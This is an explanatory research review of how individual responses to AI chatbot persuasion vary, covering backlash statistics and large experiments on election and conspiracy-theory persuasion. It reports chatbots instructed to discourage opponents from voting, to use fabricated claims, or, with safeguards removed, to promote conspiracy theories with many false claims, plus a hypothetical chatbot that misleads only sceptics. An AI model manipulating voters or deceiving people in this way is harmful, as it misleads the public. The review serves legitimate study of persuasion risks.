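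The program divides people into groups where the difference in effect looks large, and some differences look large by chance. Many researchers therefore use "honest" estimation, in which they choose the groups with half the data and measure the effects with the other half. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. Honest estimation worked reasonably well when differences between people were small or hard to detect, which is probably the usual situation in persuasion research.

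Another approach is to fit all the interactions at once, with a penalty for using many of them. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Randomized Program Evaluation* (Imai and Ratkovic, 2013) presents a version that keeps only the few traits that seem to matter, which makes the result easier to interpret.

These methods still estimate group averages, although software often labels their output "individual effects". Two people who gave identical answers beforehand get the same prediction, even if the chatbot persuaded one and moved the other in the opposite direction.

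### Why counting people who moved away doesn't measure backlash

Counting the people whose ratings moved away from the persuader's position does not measure backlash, because ratings also vary at random from one moment to the next. Suppose a chatbot raises everyone's rating by exactly 7 points, and random variation adds a normally distributed change with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15. About 32% of people will have a random drop of more than 7 points and so appear to move away, even though the chatbot repelled nobody.

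Now suppose there is real backlash. The chatbot pushes a tenth of people away by 10 points and moves everyone else 8.9 points closer, so the average effect is still 7 points. About 32% of people again appear to move away, nearly the same share as when no one is repelled.

### How much individual effects could vary

The spread of ratings gives a little more information. If a chatbot affected everyone equally, it would shift all the ratings without spreading them out. In general,

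variance of individual effects = variance with the conversation + variance without it − 2 × covariance

The covariance describes how people's two possible ratings vary together, and researchers can't measure it because they see only one of the two ratings for each person. But its possible range is limited, so the standard deviation of individual effects must lie between the difference and the sum of the two groups' standard deviations.

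Suppose the change in people's ratings has a standard deviation of 17 points among those who talked to a chatbot and 15 in the control group. The standard deviation of the individual effects could then be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. If the effect on a person is unrelated to how their rating would have changed without the chatbot, that standard deviation is √(17² − 15²), or 8 points. The table shows what each figure would mean if the average effect is 7 points and individual effects follow a bell curve.

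| Standard deviation of individual effects | Who moves most towards the persuader | Share pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | People whose ratings would have risen most anyway | 0.02% |
| 8 | Unrelated to how ratings would have changed | 19% |
| 32 | People whose ratings would have fallen most | 41% |

The same data fit all three rows. The possible range for the share of people pushed away is even wider if the individual effects need not follow a bell curve. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) describes limits on the distribution of effects that date from Makarov's work in 1982. If each group's changes follow a bell curve, these limits allow that share to be anything from almost zero to about 82%. The upper figure would require the chatbot to repel many people slightly and persuade a minority a great deal, which may be implausible but is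 consistent with the ratings.

Equal spreads don't prove that everyone responded alike either. If both standard deviations were 15, the individual effects could still have a standard deviation of up to 30.

Statisticians can narrow the range somewhat. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) gives tighter limits for outcomes on a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 to 100. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) first works out how much of the variation the measured traits explain, leaving only the rest uncertain. This is another reason to measure traits such as reactance and distrust, since any variation they explain reduces the uncertainty.

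### Ceilings and regression to the mean

Even correct group effects can mislead about who is persuadable, because a rating scale doesn't record all shifts in opinion equally. Suppose a message shifts everyone's underlying opinion by half a standard deviation, and researchers ask whether people support a policy.

| Group | Support without the message | Support with it | Rise in points | Persuasion rate |
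|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 5% | 12.6% | 7.6 | 8% |
| Undecided | 50% | 69.1% | 19.1 | 38% |
| Supporters | 95% | 98.4% | 3.4 | 68% |

Judging by the rise in points, opponents were about twice as persuadable as supporters. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) analyses the measure in the last column, which divides the rise by the share of people who wouldn't have supported the policy anyway, to leave out "preaching to the converted". By this measure, supporters look far more persuadable than opponents. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) includes another measure, which leaves out the people whom the message fails to win over. These three measures capture different things and none is the correct one, so anyone who claims that opponents are easier or harder to persuade than supporters should state which scale they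 are using.

The persuasion rate is no help in finding backlash. Jun and Lee's formula assumes that the message turns nobody against the policy.

Regression to the mean is a separate problem. A low first rating often reflects both a low opinion and chance, such as a passing mood or a misread question. The same chance influences are unlikely to recur, so the next rating tends to be closer to the average. If ratings have an average of 50 and the same spread both times, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two, people who start at 20 will average 26 the next time, and people who start at 80 will average 74. The table shows the same example with a chatbot whose true effect on everyone is 5 points.

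| Group | First rating | Second rating, control | Second rating, after chatbot | Before-and-after change | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial opponents | 20 | 26 | 31 | +11 | +5 |
| Firm supporters | 80 | 74 | 79 | −1 | +5 |

Comparing each group with its own control group gives the right answer. The before-and-after changes alone would wrongly suggest that the chatbot was excellent at persuading opponents and slightly repelled its own supporters. Subtracting one overall control average from both groups would not correct this error.

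Another remedy is to take two ratings before the conversation. Researchers can use the first to decide who counts as an opponent and the second as the starting point for measuring change. Most of the chance error that put people in the group will not recur in the second rating. Ratings taken before the conversation also make the estimates more precise, which is the main argument for them in *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*.

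Even with a control group, an experiment cannot detect an increase in people who already score at the top of the scale. In an experiment in *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), people rated how certain they were about a political issue they cared deeply about. The average was 97 out of 100, and 71% chose the maximum, so the scale could hardly register any increase in certainty. Velez and Liu therefore developed two scales that could still record changes among committed people, one for how extreme an opinion is and one for how willing people are to defend it.

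### Evidence on backlash

Belief in backlash comes largely from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Students read mixed evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime, and students on both sides reported becoming more convinced of their original view. The experiment relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed, and later researchers who measured attitudes directly failed to reproduce the result.

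Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backlash in three experiments with proper comparison groups. They reasoned that an experiment can prove that backlash happened but can't prove that it didn't. If a group's average opinion moves away from the position the information supports, at least some members must have experienced backlash. If the average moves towards that position, some members may still have moved away from it.

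In the first experiment, run shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 Americans saw charts suggesting that gun control works, charts suggesting that it doesn't, or no charts. In the second, about 1,170 people were shown videos for and against raising the minimum wage. The third, with almost 700 people, was a redesigned version of the death penalty experiment. Guess and Coppock estimated effects separately for people who began as supporters and opponents of each policy. Of 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 of those were statistically significant. The exception was small and well within the range of chance. Charts against gun control lowered support for it by about 7 percentage points among people who favoured it, whose support should have risen if the backlash theory were right.

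Guess and Coppock (2020) also used a method related to causal forests to predict the effect on each participant from all the measured traits. For information in favour of a policy, 93% of the predictions were in the expected direction, and none of the rest was clearly below zero. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later list of corrections, reports that repeating this analysis gives between 97.7% and 99.6%. Each prediction is an average for people with similar traits, so these percentages don't show how many individuals escaped backlash.

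The minimum wage experiment gave some sign that individuals differed. Participants named the wage they thought right, and their answers had a standard deviation of $2.77 after neutral videos and $4.28 after a particular pair of videos, one for a rise and one against. By the rule above, the individual effects of that pair had a standard deviation of at least about $1.50. But Guess and Coppock point out that a wider spread could also mean the information moved some people much further than others in the same direction.

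Coppock's book extends the argument to many more experiments. It argues that people with opposing views respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts, so the gap between their opinions remains. Coppock acknowledges that the strong version of this thesis, that everyone moves by exactly the same amount, is false. The weak version is that there is no backlash, and none of the experiments in the book found any. The summary of the published book (2022) calls backlash "rare to nonexistent".

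A small average effect could hide large effects in opposite directions, as it did for persuader C in the earlier table. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for this in 59 experiments on 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants. The adverts moved opinions of candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents, in different states, and at different stages of the campaign.

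### Objections

The best counter-evidence comes from Velez and Liu, who suspected that earlier studies had used issues participants didn't care about enough. They asked people to describe the issue that mattered most to them, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against their position. Brief, neutral arguments did not make people more extreme. A strongly worded but civil paragraph moved them about half a point towards the other side on a seven-point scale. But harsh, emotional attacks on their position made people more extreme.

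In their first test of hostile arguments, Velez and Liu changed both the tone and the rating scales, so the new scales might have explained the result. Their last experiment used the new scales for both civil and hostile arguments, and only the hostile ones made people more extreme. Hostility therefore seems to matter, at least when people care a lot about the issue. The finding does not contradict Guess and Coppock, who used fairly dry material and suggested that insults might produce backlash.

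Other critics question how much of ordinary persuasion the thesis covers. Coppock excludes "group cues", messages about which groups support a policy. Hearing that Republican politicians favour a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats, a pattern the book does not find with other messages. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientists John Sides and Eunji Kim doubt that many real political messages come without such cues. Jamie Druckman asks how often campaigns still send everyone the same message. This matters for adaptive persuaders because even parallel responses to one message are weak evidence of how a sceptic would respond to a different one.

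Sides also questions whether movement in the same direction is enough to count as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. This happened in the death penalty experiment. According to the corrected figures, seeing two reports in favour of the death penalty rather than two against raised support by 0.68 points among its supporters and 0.23 among its opponents. Some gaps like this may come from the rating scale, as Coppock argues, but an experimenter who wants to know who resists shouldn't dismiss them.

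The absence of backlash also doesn't show that people weigh evidence fairly. Andrew Little, another critic, argues that people who want to keep their beliefs will often discount unwelcome evidence, which makes its effect smaller without reversing it. If he is right, researchers who look only for backlash will miss most resistance.

Guess and Coppock divided people by starting opinion, party, ideology, and how extreme, consistent and important their views were, but did not measure trait reactance or distrust of the source. If sceptics like persuader C's were spread evenly across these groups, they could have moved the other way without showing up in any group's average.

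Finally, the participants in these experiments read or watched material that couldn't reply. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that people may respond differently when arguing with an opponent, and talking with a chatbot is much more like that than reading a chart is.

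## Randomised conversations, divided by starting opinion and traits

Four large projects have randomly assigned people to persuasive conversations and compared how different groups responded. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue with UK adults about 707 political issues. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied voters before elections in the US, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

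All four used scales from 0 to 100, but their main figures measure different things.

| Experiment | What the main figure compares | Points |
|---|---|---|
| UK political issues | People who talked to a persuasive AI, and a control group | 9.4 |
| US election | People who talked to a pro-Trump AI, and to a pro-Harris AI | 2.9 |
| Canadian election | People who talked to a pro-Poilievre AI, and to a pro-Carney AI | 10.0 |
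| Polish election | People who talked to a pro-Nawrocki AI, and to a pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 |
| AI against elite debaters | People who talked to an AI, and to a debater | 4.6 |
| Conspiracy theories | The same people before and after an AI argued for the theory | 13.6 |

The Canadian figure is slightly larger than the first one, but it adds together the effects of two opposing chatbots. Measured by the change from before the conversation to after it, one chatbot moved people 4.6 points towards Mark Carney and the other moved them 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre.

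### Starting opinion

Initial opponents in the UK experiments moved by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall, so everyone else must have moved by less than 9.4. If opponents were 40% of the recipients (an invented share), the others would have moved by about 5.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation. They trained a random forest, which is related to the causal forest but predicts outcomes instead of effects, on how far opinion moved in each condition. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion from data the forest had not been trained on. The measured effect of those conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among initial opponents, according to the July 2025 preprint.

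With the same invented share of 40%, the stronger persuader would gain 11.3 points among opponents and only 3.3 among other people, so about 70% of its improvement would come from opponents. The 26.5 estimate is less certain than the others because it rests only on the opponents among 500 conversations. The AI was also less accurate in these conversations, where 29.7% of its checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. It made 22.1 such claims on average, compared with 5.6.

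Neither figure separates mild opponents from committed ones. Lin and colleagues made that distinction in a small experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, dividing 501 people by how strongly they supported or opposed legalisation. Strong opponents talked either to an AI that argued for a yes vote or to one that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters talked either to an AI that argued for a no vote or to the one about cats. Everyone else talked to an AI randomly assigned to argue for yes or for no.

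| Group | People | Comparison | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | AI for yes, against cats and dogs | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| In between | 193 | AI for yes, against AI for no | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strong supporters | 209 | AI for no, against cats and dogs | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

Both committed groups moved towards the position of an AI that argued against them, so there was no backlash on average. If the two AIs were equally effective, the people in between moved about 11 points in each direction.

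The opponents seem to have moved more than twice as far as the supporters, but the 9.3-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 4.7, which puts it right at the conventional threshold for significance. The two groups also heard opposite arguments, and the case for legalisation may have been better. There were only 99 strong opponents, so splitting them further, for example by trust in AI, would have left about 25 people in each cell, too few to learn much from.

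Another way to measure the effect on opponents is to count how many changed sides. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of initial opponents who talked to an AI ended up supporting its position. Among those who talked to a human, the figure was between 24% and 34%, depending on the kind of persuader.

These rates depend on how far from the midpoint people start. Someone at 48 becomes a supporter by moving three points, while someone at 10 could move 35 points and still be an opponent. Some people near the middle would also have crossed without any persuasion, so the AI probably converted fewer than 48% of the opponents it talked to. The comparison between AI and humans is still fair because participants were randomly assigned to their conversation partners.

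Averages have the opposite weakness, because they count small concessions from people who remain firmly opposed. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' paper, objected in the published peer reviews that moving from 100 to 98 is an intangible concession, and asked how many people had actually switched.

### When the AI has different instructions for opponents

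In the election experiments, the AI was told whether it was talking to a supporter or an opponent of its candidate. Its instructions in the US included the person's preferred candidate, their rating of the two candidates, how likely they were to vote and the topic they cared about most. It had to move both groups towards its candidate, but also encourage supporters to vote and persuade opponents to stay at home, for instance by pointing out that a single vote would not change the result.

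The AI treated the two groups differently, so a difference between them could come from the people or from the AI's instructions. For this reason, Lin and colleagues analysed supporters and opponents separately when they looked at turnout.

The AI mostly changed the candidate preferences of its candidate's opponents and mostly raised the turnout intentions of supporters. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI rated themselves 2.4 points more likely. When the AI tried to discourage opponents from voting, their stated likelihood of voting changed by less than half a point, which is within the range of chance.

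The second result is surprising because more than half of these voters had put their chance of voting at 100%, which left plenty of room for it to fall. Many opponents apparently shifted somewhat in their views of the candidates but not in their intention to vote. Reactance is one possible explanation, since many people value the freedom to vote and the AI was asking them to give it up. Or the AI may have made a weak case for staying at home. Either way, the same people resisted one of the AI's requests more than the other, and a single resistance score would have missed that difference.

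The effect on supporters' turnout was less consistent in the other two countries. In Canada, where the AI had no instructions to discourage opponents from voting, neither candidate's AI detectably raised turnout intentions among that candidate's supporters. In Poland, Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters reported turnout intentions 4.4 points higher after talking to the AI for him than after talking to the rival AI. The AI for Karol Nawrocki had no detectable effect on turnout intentions among Nawrocki's supporters.

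In the United States, Trump supporters' preferences also moved more easily than Harris supporters'. The two AIs' effects differed by about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation towards Trump, and by 2.1 points among people one standard deviation towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, differences between the camps were not statistically significant.

In Poland, Nawrocki's supporters ended up 3.3 points closer to his rival after talking with a pro-Nawrocki AI that was told to avoid facts. Lin and colleagues say the AI caused this apparent backlash. But the result is a before-and-after change among people who started towards one end of the scale, and regression to the mean would produce a change in the same direction. A control group of Nawrocki supporters who talked about something else would have shown how much of the change was due to the AI.

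When the researchers asked Americans whom they would vote for, the difference between supporters and opponents was no longer detectable. The pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that winning over opponents and mobilising supporters contributed similar amounts. The vote shares alone would not show that the AI had affected the two groups differently.

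### AI's lead over human persuaders

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues divided recipients in more ways than any of the others. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions and then chatted by text with a randomly chosen AI or human.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

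Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. After eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7. The AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments.

The researchers then divided recipients into 49 groups by 14 demographic, political and psychological variables. The AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. After correction for multiple testing, the lead varied significantly with only two variables, initial agreement and knowledge of the issue. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 among those at the 75th. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

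The splits measure how much more the AI moved people than humans did. They don't show that AI persuades nearly everyone about equally, because they don't measure how much the AI itself moved each group. The table shows three invented groups.

| Invented group | Effect of AI | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | +16 | +10 | 6 |
| Sceptical | +8 | +2 | 6 |
| Hostile | −1 | −7 | 6 |

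An analysis of AI's lead over human persuaders would show no difference between these groups, even though the AI persuaded trusting people twice as much as sceptics and pushed the hostile group away. People who resist all persuasion, such as those high in trait reactance, could easily produce this pattern. The lead helps in deciding whether to worry about campaigns replacing canvassers with chatbots, but it doesn't show who resists chatbots.

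The recipients were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Many may have guessed, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. But people who distrust AI can discount its arguments only if they suspect they are talking to one, so an experiment like this probably understates how much distrust matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

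The result for knowledge fits the researchers' explanation of why the AI was more persuasive. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Making so many claims should be less persuasive to someone who has already heard many of them, much as McGuire's inoculated people had their answers ready. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

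The AI also outperformed human canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the opinion change did not last. The researchers recontacted people in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. These are averages over everyone who came back, so they don't show whether converted opponents reverted more or less than other people.

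### Equal averages with different distributions

Starting opinion complicates all these comparisons because supporters and opponents differ in many other ways. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigning an AI to argue that it was true or that it was false. Similar people therefore heard each side, and hardly anyone began as a committed opponent of either. The four experiments included 3,996 Americans in total.

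In the first, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o produced a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Neither direction had a consistent advantage across models. Among the newer ones, Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat better at promoting conspiracies and Gemini 3 Pro at debunking them.

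The distributions differed, however. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for the theory more often produced small changes, and seems to have convinced many people that the theory might contain some truth. Arguing against it apparently led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

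People were randomly assigned to hear one side, so the difference between the distributions is good evidence that the two kinds of argument worked differently. Costello and colleagues noticed this difference after the fact, but found it again in the fourth experiment. The scale may explain part of the difference, because belief started at about 55 on average, which left a little more room to fall than to rise.

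A distribution like this can't identify the people who resisted, because someone who barely moved when the AI argued for a theory might have abandoned it if the AI had argued against it. But it does show that two persuaders with nearly equal average effects can differ in how many people barely change their opinions.

Averages can also hide conversations in which the AI did not follow its instructions. In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate claims. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while debunking still moved people by 11.0 points. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory. In these, it often argued against the theory instead, and belief dropped by 14.4 points. GPT-5.2 attempted to promote the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was told to, and belief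 fell by 14 points on average.

This could also distort group effects. If an AI refuses more often when the theory is wilder, people who name wild theories will appear to resist persuasion, even though the AI never tried to persuade many of them. Researchers need to check how often the AI really tried to persuade people in each group before they call any group resistant.

Changes in people's beliefs also did not always lead to similar changes in what they were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than nine points, which was not statistically significant, although both models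 had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may have worried about their reputations, or wanted to be more certain before posting publicly.

Some people changed what they would post even though their beliefs did not change. Among participants whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position, debunking affected sharing more than promotion did, and the difference was as large as it was among all participants. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the analysis groups people by something measured after the conversation. Still, it is a reason not to call someone unaffected just because one rating stayed the same.

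The people the AI had persuaded gave up their new beliefs when a second conversation corrected the false claims in the first experiment. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started.

### Trust in AI and other traits

Three of these experiments also used causal forests to look for traits that predict resistance. Lin and colleagues included 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, among them age, education, religion, political views, interest in politics, everyday use of AI and trust in AI. They built each forest with data from some of the participants and estimated the effects with data from the rest. Trust in AI was the most important trait in Canada, where people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less.

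These rankings are weak evidence. A trait's importance here reflects how often the forest used it to divide people, not how much it changes the effect. The analyses were exploratory, and the Canadian forest used only the main condition, with 766 people. Forests grown from samples of this size could easily rank the traits differently in a repeat of the experiment, so the two countries' voters may not really differ.

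Costello and colleagues had more data because they pooled their four experiments. They measured the gap in final belief between people who heard the AI argue for a theory and people who heard it argue against. The gap was 17.5 points in the quarter of participants the forest predicted to be hardest to move, and 39.1 points in the quarter it predicted to be easiest. Even the hardest quarter moved by an average of almost nine points in each direction.

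| Trait or topic | Change in the gap between the two sides |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI, one standard deviation higher | +5.4 |
| Use of AI, more frequent | −4.2 |
| Education, higher | −1.6 |
| Political views, religiosity, race, age | No reliable association |
| Theory about 9/11, rather than about Area 51 | +20.4 |

Trust in AI is the best-supported of these predictors. It was the strongest predictor in Canada and among the strongest here. In earlier conspiracy research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, each one-step increase in trust was associated with about two points more persuasion. In the new experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more readily whether the AI was right or wrong. Trust therefore seems to make people more open to AI persuasion in general, and gives them no particular protection against bad arguments.

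Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which is odd because people who use AI a lot presumably tend to trust it. If frequent use and trust go together but have opposite effects on persuasion, a researcher who measures only one of them will misjudge its effect. Frequent users may have learned that chatbots can argue for almost anything. They may also have noticed that a chatbot will change its answer under pressure, which on Tomaino's account should make them argue back. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

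Age showed no reliable association with persuasion in the American data, but it was the strongest predictor in the Polish data. Both results could be right, since the topics and countries differed, but the Polish result needs replicating before anyone designs a test around it.

The theory a person chose mattered about as much as anything about the person. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51. Because people chose their own theories, some of this difference may reflect who chose each one. The difference still suggests that a person who seems resistant on one topic may be persuadable on another.

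None of the four papers names trait reactance among the traits it examined. It isn't in the lists that Lin and colleagues give for their forests, or among the nine pieces of personal information that Hackenburg and colleagues collected in 2025 to personalise messages. Those nine do include trust in AI, confidence in one's opinion and the importance of the issue. The main text of the 2026 comparison with humans names only two of the 14 variables, starting opinion and issue knowledge. So some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence about the trait that psychologists have most often used to explain resistance.

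### What the AI told different people

To detect a persuader such as D, the invented chatbot that misled only sceptics, researchers have to compare what the AI said to different people. Only Lin and colleagues report such a comparison of accuracy.

In the ballot experiment, another AI fact-checked the persuading AI's claims, which received a median score of 90 out of 100. Claims made to strong opponents and strong supporters of legalisation scored 5.5 points higher than claims made to people in between. The persuading AI argued against the view of every strong opponent and strong supporter, so it was slightly more accurate with the people who disagreed with it most, which is the reverse of what D does.

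The AI's instructions included each person's initial rating and reasons, along with a direction to keep people with strong views engaged. People with strong views may also have written more detailed reasons, which could have led the AI to reply more carefully. We can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered, and it covered one ballot question and about 500 people. It also didn't compare people who trust AI with people who don't.

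The other accuracy results compare models, instructions and sides. In the US election experiment, the pro-Trump AI scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris AI. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's relevant claims were false when it promoted a conspiracy, against 4.5% when it debunked one. Participants were assigned to a side at random, so no group was systematically given the less accurate AI. A real campaign would choose its audience. If one side's chatbot is less accurate and the campaign uses it mainly to convert the other side's voters, those voters will receive more false claims than anyone else, even though the AI isn't adapting to them.

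An adaptive persuader would have more reason to lie to sceptics if lies persuaded better than the truth, but on political issues they don't seem to. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered much more than their accuracy. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on that research and the election experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

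Conspiracy theories are different, probably because fewer true claims support them. When GPT-4o argued for a theory as instructed but could make only accurate claims, its effect was only 64% as large as usual. A persuader defending a false conclusion would therefore gain something from lying. It might gain most with people who know the topic and have already heard the true claims, but none of these experiments tested that.

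People are unlikely to notice such lies. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Asking sceptics whether the AI misled them therefore can't replace fact-checking its claims.

Lin and colleagues also had two language models record which of 27 persuasion strategies the AI used, such as telling stories, being polite or citing evidence. They left out one strategy, answering the person's objections, because how often the AI does this depends on how often the person objects, which probably also predicts whether that person will change their mind. A correlation between the strategy and persuasion would therefore be weak evidence that answering objections persuades people. But researchers who want to know how AI treats people who resist by arguing back have to study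 these answers. They could avoid the problem by comparing how the AI replies to similar objections from people who differ in some trait measured beforehand.

Another part of the same research suggests a cheap way to check whether models are less accurate with sceptics. To test whether other models were also less accurate when arguing for Trump, Lin and colleagues gave 12 of them the instructions and opening messages from 400 participants and fact-checked the first replies. All 12 were. Researchers could sort replies like these by the participant's starting opinion or trust in AI instead. This would cover only the opening of each conversation, before most people have had a chance to object.

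## Repeated conversations, and people who decline to talk

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one conversation on people who had agreed to have it. Their results don't cover people who are persuaded in the first conversation but resist by the fourth, or people who never start one.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people through four weekly conversations with a language model. A companion paper named after the project, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), describes the data. A panel company invited 2,545 Italian adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and region. In the end, 814 people finished all four conversations, and the researchers analysed data from 770 of them.

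Each person talked to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model, chosen at random. The topic was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation, and each person kept the same model and topic every week. People began by writing at least 50 words about their view, and each conversation lasted ten turns.

The chatbot had no position to argue for. It had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the person's opening message, and later instructions never to let the person change the subject. The website also suggested replies that challenged the chatbot, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?"

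After each conversation, people used sliders to rate how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also rated how human the chatbot seemed and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

Conviction changed little over time, and people who were very convinced of their arguments after the first conversation rarely became much less convinced in later weeks. Reported opinion change varied more from person to person, and trust in language models predicted it best. People who were more agreeable, were more extraverted or enjoyed difficult thinking more also tended to report more change.

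Someone can report both full conviction and a changed opinion. One participant quoted in the data paper gave 100 for conviction and 50 for opinion change. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people may feel the force of an argument and still keep their view, so they treat reported opinion change as a feeling of having been influenced. The participant may also have been inattentive, since their written answer begins with a textbook definition of climate change and a bulleted list of causes.

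### What a separate baseline for each person explains

Carrillo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers about opinion change. The measured features, such as trust, personality, age, topic and the language used in the conversation, explained 17% of the variation. Adding a separate baseline for each person raised this to 55%.

Suppose Anna rates her opinion change at 70, 75, 65 and 70 over the four weeks, and Bruno rates his at 20, 15, 25 and 20. If they have the same age and the same trust and personality scores, a model that uses only these features can't distinguish them. Adding a separate baseline for each person, about 70 for Anna and 20 for Bruno, makes the model fit their answers well but leaves the difference between them unexplained.

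Measured features therefore account for 17% of the variation, and stable differences between people that those features miss account for another 38%. The remaining 45% is mostly change in the same person's answers from week to week. A baseline is available only for someone who has already answered several times, so a researcher predicting in advance who will resist can use only the measured features, which account for 17% of the variation.

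The 38% figure is still interesting, because a single conversation can't show whether the same people report being influenced every time. But it may partly reflect how people use sliders, since some people might give high ratings whenever they are asked whether an experience affected them.

A random forest explained 34% of the variation, more than the measured features had in the first model. It may have found combinations of traits that the simpler model missed. But each person contributed four conversations. If a person's conversations were split between the training and test data, some of the forest's accuracy could have come from matching that person's age, household size and personality scores across the two sets.

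### Whether AI persuades only susceptible people

The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Showing that AI persuades *only* susceptible people requires showing that it doesn't persuade the rest, but Talk2AI had no control group whose members discussed something else. Comparison groups are feasible in repeated studies. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a language model every day for five days. The study compared personalised models with a plain one, although it did not compare persuasion with no persuasion.

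The stable conviction ratings are also weaker evidence of resistance than they seem, because people first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had lowered everyone's conviction by 15 points and the later ones hadn't changed it, the ratings would have looked just as stable.

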